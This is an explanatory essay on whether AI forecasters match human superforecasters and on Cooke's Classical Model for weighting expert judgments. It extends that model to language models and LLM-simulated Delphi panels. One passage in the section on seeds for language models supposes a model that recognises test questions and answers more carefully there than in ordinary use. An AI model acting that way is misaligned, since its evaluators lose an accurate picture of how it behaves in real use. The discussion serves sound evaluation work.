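In spring 2025, the gap between people and models was like one side giving a 57% probability to what then happened and the other giving 70%. By summer 2026, it was like the gap between 69.8% and 70%. Wilson (2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval in the table is calculated from that figure. Either side could still have a true lead of several points. The small improvement since spring 2026 is not evidence of progress (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is far too large to attribute to chance.

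In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the rest, though Metaculus cautions against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions.

People still did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Pooling more bots did not help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the best ten bots had done in 2024. In spring, teams of two to ten bots had scored about −2 and larger teams had done worse, apparently because weaker bots diluted the good ones. A council that took the median forecast of a dozen random systems would be much less accurate than the headline result suggests.

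A general-purpose chatbot would forecast less well than the strongest bots, which search several sources, run many forecasts on one question and combine them. Metaculus runs simpler bots that search once and give a single short prompt to one model. The best of these came 18th out of 173 in spring. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. The specialised systems are still inexpensive: the leading entrants in an autumn 2025 survey spent about $1.40 a question, whereas Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

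### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also holds a contest each season, the Metaculus Cup, in which anyone can compete on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people came first and second and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recorded that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. When the summer Cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, according to Agence France-Presse's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

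De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match. With hundreds of entrants and only fifty questions, the winner must have been lucky as well as good. Bots finished near the top two seasons in a row, which is better evidence of skill than the win itself and fits the FutureEval results. A simple Metaculus bot in the spring Cup came 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, so here too only a few systems did well.

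### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute compared improving models with a human record not updated since July 2024, and on different questions. The institute had acknowledged this in its own caveats. The institute defends the difficulty adjustment with simulations, in which the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by plain Brier scores.

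Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, has since checked part of this on the real data in *The Copier Line*, and found that forecasters tend to gain on the market when its price is close to 50%. A set with many such questions could therefore make whoever answered it look better. The superforecasters' set did have fewer questions that the market priced as almost certain, but correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006, in their favour. Their lead over the market was 0.0173. The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and those count for half of their overall score.

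Good Judgment also considers the panel too small and too rushed to show what superforecasters can do. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts the average at about eight forecasters per question, each working alone through a large batch under time pressure. Good Judgment's own basic service uses at least 16, who work in teams, challenge one another's reasoning and update their forecasts. The institute's lists of caveats do not mention the panel's working conditions. If those conditions made the panel less accurate, models may have matched superforecasters' hurried individual work but not their best work.

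Another complaint is that half the questions come from databases, where a machine can look up the history of a series and calculate how often it rises. The templates are also public now, so developers can prepare for them. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees that dataset questions favour models, so it drew attention to Cassi's result on market questions, which it says often require judgment about novel events. It also planned to revise the dataset questions in the autumn.

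Finally, a system can win by luck if developers keep entering new ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If 20 independent entries each had a 5% chance of passing the superforecasters by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Entries that answer the same questions are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. But ForecastBench had scored more than 500 entries by August. Luck may explain why four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 and only one did in mid-April.

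The institute keeps new systems off its main leaderboard for 50 days to reduce the effect of early luck. This helps, but only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stay there.

FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Its human forecasts are current, its Pros can confer, its questions don't come from templates, and it chooses the bot team using separate questions. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of 2024 and 2025, but the results from the two seasons of 2026 no longer support it. Those results make parity between people and models on short-run questions more believable than ForecastBench alone could.

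### Repeating the market price

Prediction markets are fairly accurate, so a system can earn a good score by finding the current price and repeating it. Most ForecastBench entrants see a price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the market's figure exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus worked out what copying is worth. ForecastBench computes a forecaster's score on market questions as

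average of (forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score) + C,

where C is the market's average Brier score over all questions, and then converts the result to the Brier Index. The market's score here comes from the price on the day forecasts are due. A perfect copy of that price makes the first term zero, and with C at 0.077 in August 2026 it would have earned 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, so copying it would have earned 70.9. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard, 204 of 273, scored no better than that. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, had 75.6, and Cassi's system had 76.6.

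C rises when the market forecasts newly resolved questions badly, which changes everyone's index. The superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April even though they hadn't changed any forecasts, so index scores are comparable only when they come from the same day.

In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 entries with the due-date price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better than the price. Dominus considers the uncorrected figures fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always the point of comparison, but is less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had ranked first on much of the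 same data.

A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems, looked for such information in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). The group fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, added a forecaster's probability, and measured how much the predictions improved in nats, the unit used for the logarithmic score. Across 25 rounds and some 371,000 forecasts, language models added about 0.001 nats per question, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.07%, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, equivalent to going from 70% to 77%.

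The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in one round. Vaticinus Research treats it as a check that the method can detect added information, not as an estimate for superforecasters in general. The model figure comes from the benchmark's standard battery, in which most models did little or no research of their own. Systems that search and use tools scored somewhat higher, but the difference was fragile.

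The *Financial Times* ran a related test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, described here from Good Judgment's summary. An AI system did as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept its probability at 100%, while the market stood in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. One correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of who has the better judgment, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

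Copying the market price is harmless for someone who only wants a good probability, although they could have looked up the price for free. It matters when no market exists, as with the question of whether the water at the town's harbour gauge will pass 2.5 metres. When ForecastBench withheld the price from its own standard models, their index on market questions fell from 68.1 to 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. A system with good search tools should do better, but its leaderboard score doesn't show how accurate it would be without a market to consult.

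### Tests on questions that have already resolved

Several studies have reported that models match superforecasters or human crowds on past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own contests and about 80 outside works, does not accept these results as proof, mainly because the answers may have leaked. A search engine can misdate an article, so that a system asked to forecast an election reads a report of the result. The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers usually state a cut-off date for a model's knowledge, but Karger and colleagues point out that this date is an estimate and that later stages of training can add newer facts. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem, and the review cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know.

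When scores are close, even a small leak of information about outcomes can affect the comparison. On ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. A system may read many results for each question, so the share of questions affected could be higher. Knowing the outcome would cut the score on a typical question from about 0.11 to almost zero, so leaks on 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 questions that were still open, but they said this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

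Another study reported a Brier score of 0.093 for a language model and 0.095 for the human crowd on 177 past questions. The model had scored 0.100 before the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. An informal check on different questions did not reproduce the model's success.

### Advice that the contests leave out

The council's hardest questions are about events decades away. ForecastBench includes ten-year forecasts, but the first will not resolve until 2034, and most forecasts scored so far had much shorter horizons. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. These scores cannot show whether accuracy over months carries over to decades.

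The contests also provide little evidence about how well people or models predict the effects of a decision. Alexander, citing conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested conditional forecasts ("if A happens, how likely is B?") about a year earlier and found models significantly worse at them than at ordinary forecasts. The researchers thought that models had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. Causal forecasts normally can't be scored, so the institute is trying to test them in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then check a causal forecast against what happens within the game.

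Good average scores can also hide poor forecasts on particular subjects. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one in September.

In all of these contests, someone other than the forecaster chose the question and decided how to settle it. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, language models proposed questions that relied on data nobody collects or whose wording left the outcome open to dispute. It gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the answer, but no benchmark currently measures skill at writing questions. A council can receive an excellent forecast of the water level at the harbour gauge, and its town can still flood if no adviser asked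 whether the sea could come up through the storm drains behind the wall.

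## Can questions with known answers show whom to trust on questions without them?

The forecasting contests test advisers on questions that resolve within months, but the height of the council's wall depends on the sea level in 2090. One way to deal with this is to ask every adviser two sets of questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, and the advisers do not. The target questions are the ones the council needs answered, and nobody knows the answers. For the target questions, the analyst then relies most on whoever did best on the seed questions.

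In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues turned this idea into a formal method, which became known as the Classical Model. It is a kind of expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. Analysts have since used it in more than a hundred panels, on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanic eruptions. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) say its main assumption is that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets.

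### From ranges to weights

Each expert answers every question, seed or target, with three numbers. The engineer might give next winter's highest tide at a neighbouring harbour a 5% chance of being below 2.0 metres, a 50% chance of being below 2.3 and a 95% chance of being below 2.6. These quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, to which the engineer gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

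When the true values are known, the analyst counts how many fell in each bin. Let M be the number of seeds, s₁ to s₄ the shares of true values in the four bins, and p₁ to p₄ the stated probabilities. The gap between them is

T = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly, or worse, through bad luck.

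If the true values of ten seeds fall 3, 2, 2, 3 across an expert's bins, T is 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)], or about 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. If they fall 0, 5, 5, 0, T is 20 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 2.1, and the score is 0.55.

| True values in each bin, lowest to highest | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
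| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The expert with counts of 3, 2, 2, 3 is overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside ranges meant to hold nine. The ranges given by the expert in the last row contained all ten, but that expert's middle estimate was too low every time, and the score penalises this bias just as heavily. The best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of true values in each bin.

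An expert could score well on calibration with very wide ranges, so the model adds an information score. For each question the analyst takes the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extends that span by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the extended span that an expert's four bins cover, the information score is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

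averaged over the questions. Suppose the question is how many centimetres the sea will rise, and the span runs from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 earn 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 earn 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also earn 1.15, despite the much wider range, because they squeeze 45% of the probability into two centimetres.

An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

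or is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the engineer has 0, 5, 5, 0 and an information score of 0.55, while a consultant has 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1.15. Their products are about 0.30 and 0.002, so the engineer gets 99% of the weight. Narrow ranges rarely rescue a badly calibrated expert, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

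To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, scores the resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. This can leave very few experts with any weight. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that one expert received all the weight in 15 of 33 studies.

The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, not of their quantiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground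 beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

### What seeds reveal about experts

A study of the North American Great Lakes applied the method to questions that nobody can ever check. Nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species that ships had brought in. For some of the targets, they estimated what fishing would have been worth if the St Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean-going ships into the lakes, had never opened. The 13 seeds were questions about the real lakes in 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed. Official reports supplied the answers after the interviews.

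The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to a few billionths, although all nine had strong credentials. An equal-weight combination scored 0.044. The performance-weighted combination used only two experts and scored 0.93, but it was tested on the same seed questions used to select them. The two combinations gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average. The invaders cost about $138 million a year, according to the performance-weighted estimate.

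Such poor scores are common. Of 320 experts in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation does not show which experts score well. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records but not with performance on the questions.

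Seed questions, which have known answers, have to resemble the target questions, which don't. Experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their scores don't predict how well they judge quantities in their own field. Technical questions do reveal differences in expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers beat students on both calibration and information. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the near future of the same field, and regard questions about past data from a neighbouring field as a last resort.

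They also want seeds and targets in the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who gave good quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on one another. This is the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein described, and it means that an adviser who forecasts tides well may not be a good judge of the economics of a sea wall.

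### Do the weights help on new questions?

In 44 of 45 early studies, weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, scored better than weighting them equally. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the analysts made this comparison with the same score and the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the others.

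The first tests gave conflicting results. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies and then none across 40. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one seed question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrate this with a coin example.

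One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined chance of heads is 50%. The test removes one toss, reweights the experts on the rest, and scores the combination on the removed toss. If that toss is a tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by 0.8/0.2, or four to one, and the combined chance of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That leaves only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction, so each removal skews the weights against the outcome being scored.

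Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the seeds, scored the result on the remaining 20%, and averaged over every possible split (45 splits for ten seeds). Performance weights scored higher on calibration multiplied by information in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would have about a one in five million chance of occurring.

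The advantage of performance weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back seed questions, they had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but gave roughly twice as much information. Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5.

However, two test questions are barely enough to detect overconfidence. A calibrated adviser would score about 0.56 on average. An adviser whose 90% ranges contained the truth only half the time, with hits and misses spread evenly across the bins, would still average about 0.26, and doubling the information would nearly make up the difference. On ten questions the same adviser would typically score about 0.01, and no plausible gain in information could make up for that. Colson and Cooke argue that small test sets handicap both methods equally,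 but that is true only if both are about equally well calibrated. A council that fears a flood more than an unnecessarily high wall might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

Median estimates avoid this difficulty. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues tried nearly every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of cases. The 75 million cases overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent cases would be, but they clearly favor performance weighting.

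The gain from weighting experts by performance is modest. Cooke and colleagues compared equal-weight and performance-weighted combinations with the common practice of averaging the experts' middle estimates. Averaging middle estimates typically gave 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight combination and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted one. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, and weighting by performance cut the remaining error by only about 12%. The comparison also reused the seed questions that had set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

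Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were only luck. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each seed among the experts a thousand times. In 20 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck would produce two or three such studies. An expert who does well on one seed therefore tends to do well on the others in the same study. The test does not show whether the same expert does well on the targets, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation might not extend to them.

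### Rewards for a deliberate mistake

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes critics' long-standing objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. The examples in the table show that the score can reward a dishonest answer. An expert who expects all ten true values to fall in the middle bins, five in each, can expect a score of 0.55 by answering honestly. The same expert would get 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low.

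Cooke responds that, given the cut-off, honesty is the best policy over a large number of seeds, but this offers little protection with ten. Deliberate cheating is probably rare, since an expert would need to know the answers well to do it. A more practical problem is that small differences in the score mean little but still change the weights. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges on ten seeds, except that four of the first expert's middle estimates are exactly right. The counting rule puts an exact hit in the bin below the median, so the first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading anything into such a difference, but with equal information scores, the second expert would get 68% of the weight between them.

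Some researchers have proposed scoring each answer with a proper rule, such as the Brier score, and adding up the results. Cooke objects that someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of an unknown coin gets the same total after 50 heads in 100 tosses as after 100 heads. That is true, but after 100 heads, a rival who had said 90% would score far better, so the Brier score would still identify the better adviser if the panel had one. Unlike the Classical Model, though, it can't show that a whole panel is badly calibrated.

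### A different set of seeds, a different expert

The weights also depend on which questions the analyst picks. Colson and Cooke found that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. A 2018 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these selections, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

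So three questions could decide whose view of the ice sheets became the panel's, though the experts were not necessarily equally good, since the other 12 never received any weight. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the weights in any particular study. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis on the same 49 studies, De Nooy (2025) found that results were more stable in panels with more experts, and that more seed questions helped some versions of the method but not others.

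Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, but even 15 is few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. With ten seed questions, the Classical Model can still identify very bad experts, because their scores are thousands of times lower than those of the best experts, but it has little power to rank the good ones.

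### When one storm decides ten seeds

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent. Suppose they are questions about the highest tide of one winter at each of ten harbours along the same coast. A perfectly calibrated engineer expects the tide at each harbour to exceed the 95% quantile one winter in twenty, but these high tides will tend to occur in the same winters. Most winters will have none, but a winter with a great storm may have eight, and that single event will sharply lower the engineer's score.

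Calleo simulated calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05, which should happen about 5% of the time. When the seed questions (those with known answers) were strongly related, 14% of the experts scored below 0.05 on ten questions, 39% on 30 and 68% on 100. The share rose because each added question seemed to add new evidence but mostly repeated the earlier ones. If every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them provides no more evidence than about 15 independent questions.

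The correction uses the design effect, which is 1 for independent seeds and grows as they become more alike. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number of seeds, and the simplest corrected score is calculated from T divided by the design effect. With a design effect of 2, the T of 15.0 for the expert with 3, 2, 2, 3 becomes 7.5, and the calibration score rises from 0.002 to about 0.06. The score for the expert with 0, 5, 5, 0 rises from 0.55 to 0.79. The correction therefore reduces the ratio between the two experts' scores from about 300 to about 14. Software for the Classical Model already had a setting for this division, but no rule for choosing the divisor.

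Calleo estimated the design effect in three published studies whose seeds asked for similar quantities in different regions and years.

| Study | Seeds | Independent seeds they are worth | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8–15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10–15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8–14 |

The correction did not change the verdict on any panel, but it did change the weight some experts received. All 15 experts in the study of political violence had scored below 0.001, and only one came near 0.05 afterwards. In the oil study, one expert had all the weight before the correction and a second received 16.5% after it, although that result disappeared when Calleo assumed that only seeds from the same region were related.

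No correction can remove the problem completely. If ten tides all come in higher than the engineer's middle estimates, the winter may have been unusual or the engineer may always guess low, and one winter's data is not enough to tell which. In simulations with new questions, weights based on the corrected scores produced combinations that were about as accurate as those based on the ordinary score, or slightly less so. The ordinary score exaggerates the evidence against everyone, but it still tends to rate the worst experts lowest.

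In the same simulations, performance weights without the cut-off had errors 14–19% lower than equal weights, while those with the cut-off did little or no better than equal weights. Choosing the cut-off that works best on a few seeds probably fits the weights too closely to those seeds.

Related seeds also weaken the evidence for the method. When an analyst splits ten tides from one stormy winter into two groups, the same weather affects both groups. An expert who happened to predict high tides will look skilled in each group, and will also beat the shuffled panels. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds in the same group, which the large cross-validation studies did not do.

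### From next winter to 2090

Hardly anyone has checked whether performance on seed questions predicts performance on target questions, because analysts use the method where target answers are missing. Colson and Cooke report that the target answers later became known in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. The best evidence on distant questions comes from forecasting research.

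Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. So a short-run advantage is some evidence about long-run accuracy on the same subject. But the finding concerns groups and subjects, so it does not show that the individual who forecast best over five years also did so over 25.

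Evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is less encouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about events ranging from a few years away to the end of the century. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. After the early questions resolved, the institute checked whether forecasters who had been more accurate on them gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports no clear relationship.

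One explanation is that short-run accuracy has no bearing on such questions. Another is that people with very different views of 2100 expected much the same of the next three years. Suppose one oceanographer expects the sea to rise 40 centimetres by 2090, and another expects 120 because a large ice sheet will start to collapse after 2050. They would give nearly identical forecasts for next winter's tides. Any result would be about equally probable on either view, so by Bayes' rule it can't favour one over the other.

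A seed can help to choose between two long-run views only if they imply different answers to it. The two oceanographers, for example, might differ on how far a particular glacier will retreat over the next five years. The analyst would have to ask them when their expectations first diverge, and that may not be until 2050. Seeds could then still show which of them gives ranges that are too narrow, but not which of them is right about the ice.

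### Seeds for a language model

The same formulas work for a language model, which can produce three quantiles as easily as an engineer can, but the model's scores are harder to interpret.

A model's training text may include the answers to the seed questions. Hanea and Nane warn that background reading for a panel must not contain these answers. An analyst can check a briefing document for them, but nobody outside the developer can check a model's training text. A model that has memorized ten past tides can give ten narrow ranges around them, earn a good calibration score and a very high information score, and receive nearly all the weight. It cannot have memorized the tides of 2090, so its ranges there could be as poor as anyone's. Seeds about the near future, which are the best kind for people, are close to essential for models unless the analyst has data that were never published.

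A model's skill can also vary more than a person's between questions that look alike. A person who understands tides at one harbour can usually make sensible judgements about the next. A model's performance may depend on how much people have written about each harbour, or on features of the data that a human analyst would not think to match. In the OpenEstimate study, one model did much better on health statistics than on pay, and in CausalDS, models' ranges missed the truth far more often when the measurements were noisy. An analyst who used seeds with clean data and targets with noisy data would have trusted those ranges far too much. Seeds for a model therefore need to match the targets in subject, wording, data quality and the amount of published material.

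A model may also recognise a seed as a test. A question that names a past year, an official source and three quantiles looks like a test, unlike a councillor's question about the wall. Hanea and Nane note that human experts also spot some seeds, particularly those about the past. But a developer may have trained a model on many questions in that format, so the model could give more careful ranges there than in ordinary conversation. Mixing seeds and targets in one list, all worded the same way, removes the most obvious clues. The council would then have to put its real question in the same form, because the seed scores apply only to answers given that way.

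Models can take very long tests. A model could make all of Bolger and Rowe's 1,546 judgments, and repeat each several times to show how much its ranges vary. Calleo's ceiling still applies. A thousand tides from one coast in one winter might give no more information than 15 independent questions, so it would be better to spread the seeds over rainfall, river levels, wave heights and several winters. The scores also apply only to the version of the model that answered. If the developer replaces it between the October seeds and the decision in spring, the council will be consulting a model it has not tested.

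## Can language models stand in for a panel of experts?

A panel of simulated experts can reproduce many of a human panel's middle estimates in under half an hour, for less than $100. But when one language model plays every expert, the simulated experts share most of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A council planning a sea wall could use such a panel to challenge its human experts' figures, but not yet to replace those experts.

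### What the steps of a human panel prevent

Analysts usually prefer a diverse group to a single expert, because its members can share information and question one another's reasoning. But if someone asked six experts around a table for a number, the first figure mentioned would tend to draw the others towards it, and junior members might defer to a professor. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report that managers of natural resources often collect expert judgments informally, despite evidence that structured procedures improve them.

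The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Each reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates, usually until they settle. Working alone at first keeps the experts from being influenced by each other's estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or to change one's mind, and the written reasons give experts something better to respond to than the group average.

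IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion. Each expert first privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess and the probability that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts should be less overconfident when they choose that probability themselves than when they must supply a 95% range. They then discuss their reasons and make a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the results. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the group does not seek consensus, and scores stay anonymous in both rounds to keep peer pressure from distorting them.

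The conversation also shows whether everyone has understood the question in the same way. In an IDEA study of African wildlife, described in *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts' comments at the opening meetings often led the organisers to revise the groups of species the experts were about to judge. IDEA's developers report in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that the procedure has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate.

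SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework of Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, ends with a single agreed distribution. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes how a facilitator takes each expert through a fixed series of questions, or asks them to place chips in bins to form a histogram. The experts then compare and discuss their answers. Finally, they agree on what a "rational impartial observer" (a concept in HSTalks' lecture on the method) would believe after hearing the discussion, even if some of them believe something different. This avoids a forced compromise, but it relies on a facilitator who can stop one forceful expert from deciding what the observer would believe.

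### Replacing the panel with models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. They gave one model five personas, each a short description of a job, a background and a way of reasoning. Their sea-level panel included a Greenland glacier specialist who reasoned from observed retreat and a computer modeller who widened ranges to allow for flaws in the simulations. Each persona received the same evidence and gave an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The model acting as facilitator summarised these answers without saying which persona gave them, and the personas then revised their answers.

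Nobody can directly check an estimate of an unobservable quantity, so Lorenz and Fritz set two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. It must be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that can be checked, and its estimates must move in the right direction when it gains or loses relevant evidence. Failing either condition disqualifies the estimator. If it meets both, it is still not proven reliable, but agreement with human experts and sound reasoning then count as corroboration. Disagreement with experts does not disqualify it, since experts can be wrong.

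Lorenz and Fritz used published success rates of AI systems on three sets of computer-security tasks as the checkable quantities. They hid one rate, showed the five personas the others, and averaged the personas' first-round estimates. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the ranges the personas considered plausible contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, so a council still lacks the range it needs to set a safety margin.

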